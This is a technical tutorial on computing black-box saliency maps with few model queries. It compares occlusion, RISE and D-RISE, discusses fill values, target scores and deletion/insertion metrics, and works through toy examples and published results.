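# Black-box saliency maps on a limited number of model queries: occlusion, RISE and more efficient methods

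## Saliency maps, black-box access and the cost of a query

A saliency map scores each part of a model's input by how much a particular output depends on it. Most work on saliency maps concerns image classifiers, neural networks that take a photograph and return a probability for each class on a fixed list. The map then appears as a heatmap over the photograph. The idea also applies to text, where the parts are words or sentences. People use saliency maps to check, for instance, whether a network that detects disease in X-rays relies on the anatomy or on a watermark.

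Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, ran ResNet50, a widely used classifier, on a photograph of several sheep, and its output included "cow" as well as "sheep". They computed a map for each class and found that the "sheep" score came from the white sheep and the "cow" score from a black one. In a second photograph, of two birds, the network gave "person" a probability of 39%, and the map for "person" put most of its weight on the left-hand bird. Such maps show which parts of an image contribute to a score, but not why. Petsiuk and colleagues suspect that ResNet50's training data contained few black sheep, which is plausible but cannot be tested with a map of one photograph.

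### Who has only black-box access

Petsiuk and colleagues made these maps by submitting altered copies of each photograph to ResNet50 and reading the probabilities it returned. They used only black-box access, in which the explainer can submit inputs and read outputs but has no access to the network's weights, activations (the intermediate values inside the network) or gradients (the rates at which the output changes with each input value). White-box access includes all of these.

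Many users of a model have only black-box access to it. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of companies that use another firm's network through a web API, an interface that accepts requests and returns results, or on specialized hardware. The same problem can arise when only part of a system is closed, for example if a hospital combines its own network with a vendor's closed model. Computing a gradient relies on the chain rule, which multiplies the derivatives of successive components, and *Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation* (2024) points out that a single closed component is enough to prevent this calculation. The hospital therefore can't compute the gradient of the final score, even though it can inspect most of its system.

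The largest commercial models normally offer only black-box access, and some providers have narrowed it. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) found that no frontier API exposed internal states or attention weights. Log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities a language model gives to possible next words or word fragments, were also becoming scarce. OpenAI had withdrawn them from its reasoning endpoints, Google had disabled them on Gemini 3.x, and Anthropic had never offered them. However, *AnswerMap* (2026), a saliency method for vision-language models (which take an image and a question and answer in words), ran on the closed model GPT-6-sol using log-probabilities from its API. A caller who gets only text back still has black-box access, but must turn the text into a number before computing a saliency map.

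A closed model can be studied indirectly by using an open one in its place. Picov and Goru (2026) do this for text in *RoPE-LIME*. They hold the closed model's answer fixed and compute the importance of each word with a smaller open model, which saves calls to the closed one. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested such substitutes in *Surrogate Fidelity*. They gave eleven language models the same yes/no reading questions, removed one sentence of the prompt at a time, and recorded how much each model's preference for "yes" over "no" changed. For the median pair of an open and a closed model, the open model's predictions accounted for about 67% of the variance in the closed model's predictions, but the figure for the effects of removing sentences was 40%. Two models can give the same answer while relying on different sentences, so a saliency map from an open model is weak evidence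 about the closed one.

### What a map costs

White-box methods usually need much less computation. Gradient methods use backpropagation, the procedure used to train networks, to calculate how fast the model's output changes with each pixel, all in one backward pass. Grad-CAM, a popular method that combines gradients with activations from a late layer of the network, also needs only one backward pass. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a reference image to the real one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) reports that this usually takes 20 to 300 steps.

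Access to a model's internals does not guarantee a better saliency map. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the function f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). At x = 1 its slope is only 0.034, so a gradient map would show x as nearly irrelevant, yet setting x to 0 lowers f by 0.993. Attention weights, which record how much a language model draws on each earlier word, also did poorly in experiments by Chlenski and colleagues. For the median pair of open models, one model's attention explained less than 1% of the variance in the other's response to removed sentences.

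Black-box methods measure such responses directly, by querying the model. A query is one evaluation of the model on one input, or forward pass, and the query budget is the number of queries that the explainer can use on one prediction. Occlusion, the oldest black-box method, hides one part of the image at a time. On a grid of 8 × 8 cells it takes 65 queries, one per cell and one for the intact image. RISE, which averages over random masks, needs thousands. *AnswerMap* produces a map on the same 8 × 8 grid from 16 queries. It cuts the image into eight rows and eight columns, queries the model on each strip alone about whether the object is there, and multiplies the row and column answers. If two objects match the question, the map also lights up the two empty cells where one object's row crosses the other's column, and further queries on the same grid cannot correct this.

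The time this takes depends on the model. *AnswerMap* took 0.4 to 1.3 seconds per map on models of 4 to 30 billion parameters. At the same rate per query, 8,000 queries would take roughly 3 to 11 minutes per image. Running queries in parallel shortens the wait but does not reduce the computation, or the bill if the provider charges per call.

### Regions, masks and a four-region example

A black-box explainer first divides the input into d regions and hides or shows each one as a whole. A region can be a grid cell, a sentence, or a superpixel, which is a connected patch of similar pixels found by a segmentation algorithm. A mask is a list of d values, 1 for each visible region and 0 for each hidden one. An image classifier needs a complete image, so the explainer replaces the hidden regions with a fill value, such as black, the mean colour or a blurred copy. If x is the original image, x′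 the fill image and z the mask stretched to the size of the image, the altered input is z·x + (1 − z)·x′, pixel by pixel. Each mask requires one query, in which the model receives the altered input and returns a target score, the single number being explained, such as the probability of "cow".

A toy model with four regions, A, B, C and D, is small enough to work out completely. One can think of a face detector for which A is the mouth, B and C are the two eyes, and D is the background. Its target score is

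f = 0.1 + 0.4A + 0.4 max(B, C),

where each letter is 1 if the region is visible and 0 if it is hidden. With everything visible f = 0.9, and with everything hidden f = 0.1. The scores for all 16 masks are:

| Visible out of B and C | A and D hidden | only D visible | only A visible | A and D visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| C only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
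| both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

(The column headings refer to A and D alone.) Region A adds 0.4 whatever else is visible, and D never changes anything. B adds 0.4 when C is hidden and nothing when C is visible, and C depends on B in the same way. This is an interaction, which means the effect of hiding one region depends on which others are hidden. Fel and colleagues expect interactions in real networks too. Hiding one eye or the mouth may barely lower the score for a face, while hiding two of these parts may lower it a lot.

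Sixteen queries are enough to test this model on every combination of its four regions. A 7 × 7 grid has 49 cells and so 2^49 masks, about 563 trillion, which is far too many to query. Any practical method has to pick a tiny share of the masks and combine their scores by some formula, and methods differ in both the masks and the formula.

### Three sources of error

The formula defines the estimand, the exact quantity that a method would return with unlimited queries. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability research often leaves the estimand implicit, so readers mistake the quantity a method measures for a different one. One of its examples is a saliency map that measures sensitivity at a single input but is used to support a claim about how the model behaves in general.

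An estimand can be computed exactly and still not answer the user's question. Hiding region B in the full image leaves the detector's score at 0.9, so B's effect is 0. Adding B to an image in which only A is visible raises the score from 0.5 to 0.9, so its effect is 0.4. Both effects are exact after two queries each, so more queries would not change them. The zero is correct for a user who wants to know whether the detector needs B, but it misleads one who wants to know whether the detector uses B at all.

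The quantity being estimated also depends on the fill value. Sarpong and Commey show this with the function f = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). Integrated Gradients gives x₁ and x₂ credit of ½ each when the reference point is (0, 0), but gives all the credit to x₂ when it is (1, 0). Both answers are correct, because they compare the same prediction with different reference points.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves how bad the mismatch can get for methods that meet two conditions. The scores must add up to the difference between the actual prediction and the average prediction on reference inputs, and in a model without interactions each feature must get the score it would get on its own. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, two of the most common methods, meet both. Among moderately rich neural networks, some models receive identical scores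 at an input but behave quite differently near it. Using the scores to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output is therefore not guaranteed to beat random guessing. The proof assumes features that can take more than a few values, so it does not directly cover regions that are simply visible or hidden. The remedy still applies to them, which is to define a precise question and then query the model on the inputs that answer it.

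**Regions that are too coarse.** If one grid cell covers both the black sheep's head and a patch of grass, the cell gets one score, and no number of queries on that grid will separate the two. A finer grid changes what the map measures and may make the map worse. *AnswerMap* tests this on 296 examples, scoring each map by how many standard deviations its value at the spot where the model itself pointed was above the map's average. Maps made from 6 rows and 6 columns, using 12 queries, scored 1.46. Maps made from 40 rows and 40 columns, using 80 queries, scored 0.22, because such thin strips hold too little context for the model to judge them.

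**Sampling error** is the difference between the map from a finite number of random queries and the estimand. Suppose the estimand is the average score over all 16 masks of the four-region example, which is 0.6. The scores have a standard deviation of about 0.26, so the mean of n independent random masks typically misses the estimand by about 0.26/√n. That is 0.026 for 100 queries and 0.013 for 400, so halving the error takes four times as many queries. On real images this error appears as speckle, and Petsiuk and colleagues attribute part of the background noise in their weaker maps to it.

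Of the three, only sampling error always shrinks, on average, as the number of queries increases. A method that hides each region once has no sampling error, and repeating its queries on the same regions returns the same map.

### How researchers score a map

Nobody knows the true saliency scores for a real network, so researchers rely on indirect measures, each with known weaknesses. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced two that have become standard. The deletion score is the area under the curve of the target score as regions (or pixels) are removed, most salient first. Lower is better, because removing what matters should make the target score collapse early. The insertion score is the area under the same kind of curve as regions are added back to an empty or blurred image, again most salient first, and higher is better.

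In the four-region example, deleting in the order A, B, C, D produces the scores 0.9, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. If these scores are plotted against the fraction removed and joined with straight lines, the area under the lines is the deletion score, 0.40. A map that wrongly ranks D ahead of A, B and C gets 0.60. The insertion scores for the same two rankings are 0.70 and 0.50. Both measures use one query for each step, in addition to the queries used to make the map.

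The pointing game score is the share of maps whose most salient pixel falls inside a box that a person has drawn around the object. This measures agreement with people, so a correct map of a network that recognises cars by the road beneath them would score badly.

Spearman rank correlation measures how similarly two maps rank the regions. A value of 1 means the same order, −1 means the reverse order, and values near 0 mean little relation. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A low correlation between two methods can arise just as easily because they estimate different quantities as because they used too few queries. Comparing a map made from few queries with one made from very many, using the same method, regions and fill value, isolates the sampling error.

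## Choosing the regions, the fill value and the score

Before making any queries, the user of a black-box method has to decide what to hide, what to replace it with and which number to read from the output. Extra queries can't make up for bad choices here, which also affect how many queries a map needs.

### Regions

The smallest possible region is one pixel. A 224 × 224 image, a common input size for classifiers, has 50,176 pixels, so hiding each one once would take 50,177 queries, including one for the unmodified image. Petsiuk and colleagues also note in *RISE* that masking pixels independently can have adversarial effects, where slight changes in pixel values cause large swings in the model's output. Most methods therefore use larger regions, often the cells of a square grid. A 7 × 7 grid has 49 cells, each 32 pixels wide, and takes 50 queries. An 11 × 11 grid has 121 cells, each about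 20 pixels wide, and takes 122 queries. A 28 × 28 grid has 784 cells, each 8 pixels wide, and takes 785 queries.

With random masks, smaller regions need more queries because each has a smaller effect to detect. Region A in the four-region example adds 0.4 to the score. One way to estimate this effect is to subtract the mean score of the masks that hide A from the mean score of those that show it. If each mask shows each region with probability ½, about 75 masks bring the standard error down to 0.04, a tenth of the effect. If A is split into quarters that add 0.1 each, a tenth of the effect is 0.01, and reaching that standard error takes about 1,500 masks, 20 times as many. The smaller effect alone multiplies the number of masks by 16. The rest of the increase comes from the noise added by the other three quarters, which are now shown or hidden independently.

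The penalty is milder when every region is subdivided, because the noise shrinks too. If d regions contribute equally and do not interact, the same relative precision takes about 100(d − 1) masks, which is 4,800 for 49 cells and 78,300 for 784. Regions in real images contribute unequally and interact, but finer grids still need more masks. In *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020) introduced D-RISE, a version of RISE for networks that draw boxes around objects and name them. They mostly used 5,000 masks on a 16 × 16 grid. Their maps on a 30 × 30 grid had more speckles, which they attributed to using too few masks for that resolution.

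No single cell size suits an image that contains both small and large objects. Coarse cells can miss a small object because it fills so little of the cell. For example, a scratch 10 pixels across covers only about a tenth of the area of a 32-pixel cell. If the cells are small, hiding one may leave plenty of evidence for a large object in view.

Superpixels adapt to the image, and computing them needs no queries. They work well if the object has clear edges, but a faint tumour may end up in the same superpixel as healthy tissue. Petsiuk and colleagues blame superpixels for the weaker maps of LIME, a method that fits a linear model to the masked queries. Their comparison can't isolate the effect of superpixels, because LIME used 1,000 queries and RISE up to 8,000, and the two methods also use different formulas. Some newer methods use earlier query results to choose which regions to split.

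Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, tested whether smaller cells improve RISE. They trained four classifiers to separate good from defective products in MVTec AD, a collection of 5,354 photographs, which they resized to 256 × 256 pixels. On an 8 × 8 grid, RISE had worse deletion scores than Grad-CAM for three of the four models. Since 32-pixel cells might be too coarse for fine defects, they repeated the test on finer grids. The deletion scores (lower is better) were:

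| Classifier | 8 × 8 grid, 200 images | 16 × 16 grid, 50 images | 32 × 32 grid, 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | 0.656 | 0.989 | 0.914 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.709 | 0.855 | 0.795 |
| ResNet18 + CBAM | 0.886 | 0.893 | 0.839 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.938 | 0.960 | 0.939 |

The finer grids made the maps worse for ViT-Tiny and Swin-Tiny and changed little for the other two models. Some of the difference may come from the images, since the first column covers 200 images and the others only 50. More importantly, every grid used 4,000 masks. In the idealised case above, that many masks give a relative error of about 13% per cell on the 8 × 8 grid and 51% on the 32 × 32 grid. The test therefore shows that finer cells don't improve RISE's maps at a fixed budget, but it doesn't show whether they would help with enough masks.

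ViT-Tiny's score of 0.989 also suggests a problem with the fill value. The deletion score averages the target score over the whole deletion, so the model's probability for its original prediction must have averaged at least 0.97 over the second half, when most of the image was gone. If a nearly empty image gets the same prediction as the full one, we learn very little from hiding regions. Jia and colleagues did not vary RISE's fill value on these photographs.

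### Fill values

Few training photographs contain black squares, so a model's response to them can be erratic. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out 16-pixel patches in ImageNet photographs and tested ResNet-50 on the results. When they hid half of each image at random, the predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". A grid of black squares looks a bit like a crossword, and the network seems to have classified the mask instead of the picture. They call this missingness bias. Hiding a quarter of the image was enough to make ResNet-50's predictions largely irrelevant to what remained, and RISE typically hides about half.

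This bias also affects the maps. Jain and colleagues made LIME maps of the same ResNet-50 predictions with eight fill colours and compared the top-ranked regions for all 28 pairs of colours. The maps agreed little more than random maps would.

Missingness bias can also favour a plausible class, which makes it harder to spot. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a classifier correctly labels "tumor". Blacking out irrelevant patches changes the label to "healthy", even though the tumour is still visible. A saliency map made from such queries would mark those patches as important to the diagnosis.

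The common fill values fail in different ways:

- **Black** is simple and removes everything, but it creates sharp edges. It makes most sense where zero already means "nothing here". Jia and colleagues also studied maps of semiconductor wafers, in which zero marks the area outside the wafer.
- **The mean colour** reduces the contrast but still leaves flat patches with visible outlines. Sridhar and colleagues found that replacement fills of this kind reduced missingness bias inconsistently.
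- **A blur** avoids sharp edges. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background may look like a balloon, and that this is less of a problem on a blurred one. But if the blurred region is small, a good classifier can often work out what was there from the surroundings.
- **Noise** removes detail but adds a texture that ordinary photographs lack. Drawing new noise for every query also adds random error to the map, which a single fixed noise image avoids.

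*Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025) compares black and blurred fills on four ImageNet models. It measures calibration error, the mismatch between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, with different fractions of the image hidden. For a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a set of patches), the largest error was 0.262 with black and 0.037 with blur. Blur reduced the largest error by factors of about four and five on two other models, but ResNet50 stayed at 0.42 with either fill. I read this as only moderate support for blur, because a blur that removed almost nothing would also keep the error low.

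Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Activation-Deactivation*, found that no fill value worked best across three networks and three sets of photographs. The choice of fill value can also reverse a ranking of explanation methods, as it did for Jia and colleagues on the wafer maps.

Another option is to keep the fill and correct the model's outputs. Decker and colleagues divide the logits, a classifier's raw class scores, by a number that depends on how much of the image is hidden. They fit that number on 200 labelled images with 10 masked copies each, or 2,000 queries per masking level. Ten levels would take 20,000 queries, but only once per model and fill value. This cut the largest calibration error by at least 80% for all four models, but it never changes which class scores highest, so it could not turn "healthy" back into "tumor". Sridhar and colleagues fit a more flexible linear correction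 that can change the top class, but the map then explains the corrected model, which may differ from the one in use. Both corrections need scores for all the classes, which many APIs do not return.

Activation-Deactivation removes the need for a fill value. Chanchal and colleagues pass the mask through the network along with the image. At chosen layers, they identify the activations that come from hidden pixels and set them to zero before they can affect later layers. When no pixels are hidden, the altered network gives exactly the same output as the original.

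To test Activation-Deactivation, researchers found a small set of pixels that was enough for a model to keep its label, then pasted those pixels onto 100 plain backgrounds. In most cases, pixel sets found with Activation-Deactivation kept the label more often than sets found with ordinary fills. In one photograph of an ibex, the sets found with four ordinary fills missed the animal completely, while the set found with Activation-Deactivation included part of it.

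The method requires inspecting and modifying the network, so people with only black-box access can't use it. The current version also works only on convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. These filters mix hidden and visible pixels at a mask's edges, and scattered random masks have many edges. Jain and colleagues avoid fills in vision transformers by dropping the hidden patches from the input sequence, but this also requires changing how the model runs.

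### Target scores

A classifier turns its logits into probabilities with the softmax function, p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j), where z_k is the logit for class k. The probability is the easiest target score to interpret, but it compresses changes near 0 and 1. Suppose hiding a region lowers the probability from 0.999 to 0.99 in one image and from 0.6 to 0.5 in another. The drops are 0.009 and 0.1 in probability but 2.3 and 0.4 in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), so their order reverses. Log-odds are useful when the model is almost certain, but they also magnify trivial changes near 0. For example, a rise from 0.0001 to 0.001 is also a change of 2.3.

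A single logit is harder to interpret because adding the same constant to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Occluding a region can therefore shift a logit without affecting the prediction. The difference between two logits cancels that constant and equals log(p_a/p_b), so a caller can compute it from the probabilities alone. It suits questions such as why the model favours "cow" over "sheep". If an API returns all the class probabilities, one set of queries is enough to compute maps for every class and every pair of classes.

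For image captions, Petsiuk and colleagues score one word at a time. They keep the earlier words fixed, mask the image and record the probability of the chosen word, P(w_k | image, w_1, …, w_(k−1)). For the caption "A horse and carriage on a city street", this gives separate maps for "horse" and "carriage". The chosen word need not be in the caption; they also made a map for "white". This method requires an API that returns the probability of a word the caller supplies.

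Object detectors are more difficult because they return many candidate boxes, and these change from one masked image to the next. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models for Safe and Trustworthy Industrial Applications* (2024) notes that LIME and RISE, when adapted to detectors, mainly explain the class and cannot account for the box's location. D-RISE compares each candidate with the target detection and multiplies three numbers:

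similarity = (overlap of the boxes) × (cosine similarity of the class probabilities) × (objectness)

The overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The cosine similarity is 1 when the two boxes' class probabilities are in the same proportions. Objectness is the detector's probability that the box contains any object, and D-RISE omits it for detectors that do not output it. The target score is the highest similarity among the candidates.

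For example, suppose the target is a dog in a 100 × 100 box. After masking, the best candidate is the same size but 20 pixels to the right, with probabilities of 0.8 for "dog" and 0.2 for "cat" and an objectness of 0.9. The overlap is 8,000/12,000 = 0.67 and the cosine similarity is 0.97, so the score is 0.67 × 0.97 × 0.9 ≈ 0.58. A low value for any factor makes the score low, so a fall in the score could come from the box or the class. It helps to save the three factors separately to see which one changed.

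Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues tested whether the score captures both. They trained a detector on images with a coloured dot at the corner of every box around a fire hydrant. When they moved the dot, the detector made false detections and drew boxes of the wrong width, and the D-RISE maps highlighted the dot. The target can also be an object that the detector missed. For one undetected backpack, the map still highlighted the straps, which suggests that the detector had responded to some of the evidence.

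D-RISE needs class probabilities for every candidate box. XAITK-Saliency's *Tutorial*, which demonstrates the method in a software toolkit, uses 200 masks on an 8 × 8 grid and fills the masked areas with the mean colour. These settings are convenient for a first run, but the original experiments used 25 times as many masks, and the tutorial does not test whether adding more masks would change the map.

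Some APIs return only a label. Suppose the face detector in the four-region example returns "face" whenever its score is above 0.4. Hiding any one region leaves the label unchanged, so a map made by hiding regions one at a time is blank. Random masks recover some of the information. Averaged over all 16 masks, showing A, B or C raises the chance of "face" by 0.25, and showing D has no effect. With the actual scores, the average effect is 0.4 for A and 0.2 each for B and C, so a map made from labels shows which regions matter but not that A matters most.

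If the model's answers vary between identical calls, repeating a query gives an estimate of the probability. This takes many queries, since 25 repeats still leave a standard error of 0.1 when the true probability is 0.5. An option that needs fewer queries is to look for something that can be determined from labels alone, such as a small set of pixels that is enough to keep the label. Chanchal and colleagues define an explanation this way.

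### A checklist of defaults

- Start with a 7 × 7 or 8 × 8 grid, which keeps the number of effects to estimate small. Use finer cells if the object is smaller than a cell, and increase the number of random masks at least in proportion to the number of cells.
- Use a strong blur for photographs, because it avoids sharp edges. If the data have a natural value for "nothing here", use that.
- Query the fully hidden image once. If its target score is close to that of the intact image, try another fill, since the model may be responding to the fill itself.
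- Repeat a few maps with a second fill value. A highlighted region that disappears may be an artefact of the first.
- Use the probability as the target score unless it is very close to 1, where log-odds show differences that the probability hides. To explain a confusion between two classes, use the difference between their logits.
- Save the complete output of every query, because trying another target score on the same masks then costs nothing.

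## Hiding one region at a time: occlusion

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used occlusion to test whether a classifier was locating the object in a photograph or relying on its surroundings. They moved a grey square across each photograph and recorded the probability the classifier assigned to the correct class at every position.

In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. If the ball was still visible, the top label became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. The strongest feature in its last convolutional layer responded to text on the car, so someone looking only at the activations would have reached a different conclusion.

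### The procedure and its cost

The usual version today has five steps:

1. Query the model on the intact image and save the target score.
2. Place a square window in the top-left corner, replace the pixels inside it with the fill value, and query the model again.
3. Subtract the new score from the original score, and assign this drop to every pixel under the window.
4. Move the window by a fixed number of pixels, the stride, and repeat until it has swept the whole image.
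5. For each pixel, average the drops from all the windows that covered it.

Zeiler and Fergus plotted the raw probability at each window position, so low values marked the important places. The subtraction and averaging follow later software such as Captum, a library of explanation methods. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a variant that fills the window with random pixel values instead of grey.

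For an image of H × W pixels, a window of w × w pixels and a stride of s, the number of queries is

(⌊(H − w)/s⌋ + 1) × (⌊(W − w)/s⌋ + 1) + 1,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and the final 1 is the query on the intact image. In their experiments for *RISE*, Petsiuk and colleagues compared their method with occlusion using a 64-pixel window and a stride of 8 on images of 224 × 224 pixels. The window fits in 160/8 + 1 = 21 positions along each side, so a map takes 21 × 21 + 1 = 442 queries. A stride of 16 would bring this down to 122.

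The formula assumes the window stays inside the image. Captum rounds up instead of down, which adds a final, cut-off window when the stride doesn't fit evenly. MathWorks offers a setting that centres the first window on the corner of the image, so a stride of 8 gives about 28 positions per side instead of 21, or roughly 780 queries in total.

Software defaults lead to very different costs. Xplique's *Occlusion sensitivity* uses a 3-pixel window and a stride of 3 unless the user changes them, and warns that small values can produce an enormous number of queries on large images. XAITK's *SlidingWindow* defaults to a 50-pixel window and a stride of 20. Captum's default stride is 1. On a 224 × 224 image, with every window inside it, the formula gives:

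| Setting | Window | Stride | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| XAITK default | 50 | 20 | 82 |
| Baseline in *RISE* | 64 | 8 | 442 |
| Xplique default | 3 | 3 | 5,477 |
| 64-pixel window with Captum's default stride | 64 | 1 | 25,922 |

If the stride equals the window size, the windows form a grid without overlap. A smaller stride makes the windows overlap, which locates the map's peak more precisely, but the map stays blurred however small the stride is. Suppose the score depends on one tiny spot and falls by 0.4 whenever the window covers it. With a 64-pixel window and a stride of 8, half of the windows that cover a pixel 32 pixels to the side also cover the spot, so that pixel gets a saliency of 0.2 even though it has no effect on the score.

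Step 5 averages the drops because windows cover the image unevenly. With the *RISE* settings, 64 windows cover a pixel near the centre, but only one covers a pixel in the corner. Adding up the drops instead would make the centre look important in almost any photograph.

### What occlusion measures well

A score of 0.3 for a grid cell means that hiding that cell lowered the target score by 0.3, which anyone can check with two queries. The map also has no sampling error, because the masks are not random.

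A score can also be negative, which means that hiding the region raised the target score. In the Pomeranian photograph, the dog's face would probably get a negative score in a map for "tennis ball", because covering the face made "tennis ball" the top label.

Occlusion is also efficient if regions do not interact. Suppose the target score is b + a₁z₁ + … + a_d z_d, where z₁ to z_d are the mask values. Hiding region i lowers the score by aᵢ, so d + 1 queries recover every effect exactly. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin et al., 2025) proves that for a linear model with a fill value of zero, ranking regions by these effects gives the lowest possible deletion score. RISE estimates a quantity that gives the same ranking, but it has to average out its sampling error first.

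Even when regions interact, occlusion correctly picks the first region to remove in the deletion test, provided the test uses the same regions, fill value and target score as the map. Its top-ranked region is by definition the one whose removal lowers the score most. Later choices can be wrong, because occlusion doesn't measure the effect of removing a region when others are already missing.

### Redundant regions

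In the four-region example, hiding the mouth (A) lowers the face detector's score from 0.9 to 0.5, while hiding one eye (B or C) or the background (D) changes nothing. Occlusion therefore returns 0.4 for A and 0 for B, C and D. Both eyes look as irrelevant as the background, although hiding them together would lower the detector's score by 0.4.

The zeros come from the estimand, so a larger budget can't correct them. Cutting the eyes into smaller regions doesn't help either.

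The ties also make the deletion score depend on an arbitrary choice. After A is removed, B, C and D are tied, so they can be removed in any order. If D happens to come last, the deletion score is 0.40, the best possible. If either eye comes last, it is 0.50.

A window large enough to cover both eyes would reveal their joint effect, but a larger window only helps if the redundant parts are close together. Hiding every pair of regions would work however far apart the parts are. That takes 6 extra queries for four regions, 1,176 for a 7 × 7 grid and 306,936 for a 28 × 28 grid, and it would still miss a cue that appears in three places.

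Conversely, occlusion overstates the combined importance of regions when a high score requires several of them at once. If the score were 0.1 + 0.8AB, hiding either A or B would lower it by 0.8. Their importance values would add up to 1.6, although hiding both would lower the score by only 0.8.

On a non-overlapping grid, we can therefore check for interactions with one extra query, by comparing the sum of all the drops with the drop from hiding the whole image. Without interactions, the two are equal. In the face detector, the drops add up to 0.4, while hiding everything lowers the score by 0.8, which suggests redundancy. A sum larger than the drop from hiding everything suggests that some regions only work together. The two kinds of interaction can cancel out, so equal values don't prove that there are no interactions.

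### Scores on image classifiers

Petsiuk and colleagues report that occlusion had the worst deletion and insertion scores on both ResNet50 and VGG16, an older classifier, behind RISE, LIME and Grad-CAM. The gaps were modest. On ResNet50, occlusion scored 0.1421 for deletion and 0.6618 for insertion, compared with 0.1232 and 0.6766 for Grad-CAM. On VGG16, occlusion scored 0.1158 and 0.5917.

Occlusion used the fewest queries of the three black-box methods, but I doubt that more would have helped it much. A stride of 2 would have taken 6,562 queries, but each would still have hidden a single 64-pixel window.

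Fel and colleagues found far worse results in their paper on Sobol attribution, a method based on how much each region contributes to the variance of the score. They compared occlusion with removing or inserting pixels in random order, on 2,000 ImageNet photographs:

| Network | Deletion, occlusion | Deletion, random | Insertion, occlusion | Insertion, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50V2 | 0.350 | 0.235 | 0.154 | 0.233 |
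| VGG16 | 0.357 | 0.168 | 0.115 | 0.166 |
| EfficientNet | 0.252 | 0.124 | 0.152 | 0.115 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.357 | 0.137 | 0.135 | 0.138 |

Occlusion's deletion scores were much worse than chance on all four networks. The insertion scores cannot be compared with those in *RISE*, because Petsiuk and colleagues started from a blurred image, which raises every method's score, while Fel and colleagues started from a plain grey one.

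The settings explain some of the gap in deletion scores. Fel and colleagues used a 20-pixel window and a stride of 20, which takes 122 queries if every window stays inside the image. A smaller window causes smaller drops and is less likely to cover two redundant parts at once. This should move the ranking towards a random order, but it is hard to see why it would make the ranking worse than random.

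More likely, the maps were scored in reverse, starting with the least important pixels. If both tests use the same fill, reversing a map swaps its deletion and insertion scores, because deleting the least important pixels first produces the same partly hidden images as inserting the most important pixels first, in the opposite order. The random scores are nearly equal in the two tests, which is consistent with both using the same fill. Swapping the scores back would give occlusion deletion scores of 0.154 on ResNet50V2 and 0.115 on VGG16, close to the 0.1421 and 0.1158 in *RISE*. Its insertion scores would then be better than random on all four networks.

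In the same paper, Fel and colleagues tested a signed version of their method, which takes the sign of each region's score from occlusion on an 11 × 11 grid, with cells of about 20 pixels and a fill of zero. Its deletion score on ResNet50V2 was 0.145, far better than random. This also suggests that occlusion got the signs right there, since wrong signs would have put the most important regions at the bottom of the ranking.

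This is an inference from the published numbers. The formula in the paper has the usual sign, so the reversal would have to come from the code or the scoring. A reversal also doesn't fully explain the EfficientNet results, where the swapped deletion score of 0.152 would still be worse than the random 0.124. Even so, 0.350 is weak evidence against occlusion, and the scores in *RISE* are a better guide.

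Mistakes of this kind are easy to make because libraries use different sign conventions. An earlier version of MONAI, a medical imaging library, subtracted the occluded probability from the original, so high values marked important regions, but a later version returns the occluded probability itself, so low values mark them. Xplique warns about a related mistake, taking absolute values before a deletion or insertion test, which moves regions with strongly negative scores to the top of the ranking. A quick check is to hide the top-ranked region and make sure the target score falls.

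In other comparisons, occlusion ranks in the middle or its rank is unclear. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2020) ranked it fifth of seven methods by insertion score, behind Grad-CAM and RISE but ahead of plain gradients and Integrated Gradients. The paper tested the methods on ResNet50 and VGG16, using two collections of everyday photographs, and described occlusion's maps as noisy.

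Picard and colleagues compared more than 15 methods on ResNet50 and found that how the methods ranked on the deletion test changed a lot with the fill value. They explain this with a linear model. Suppose one feature has a value of 2 and a weight of 1, and another has a value of 0.1 and a weight of 5. Setting them to zero lowers the output by 2 and 0.5, so the first matters more, and occlusion with a zero fill would rank it higher. If the test instead adds the same average amount of noise to each feature, the second matters more because its weight is larger, and a plain gradient map gives the better ranking.

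Their experiments are less informative about occlusion as people normally use it. They ran every method with Xplique's default settings, and the documented default for occlusion is a 3 × 3-pixel window. On a 224 × 224 image, this hides about 0.02% of the pixels at a time, which may barely change a classifier's output.

### Leaving out one word at a time

Text needs no fill value, because the explainer can delete a word. A 200-word review takes 201 queries. Interpreto, a library for explaining language models, also lets users remove single tokens (words or word fragments) or whole sentences. Removing one sentence at a time from a ten-sentence review takes only 11 queries.

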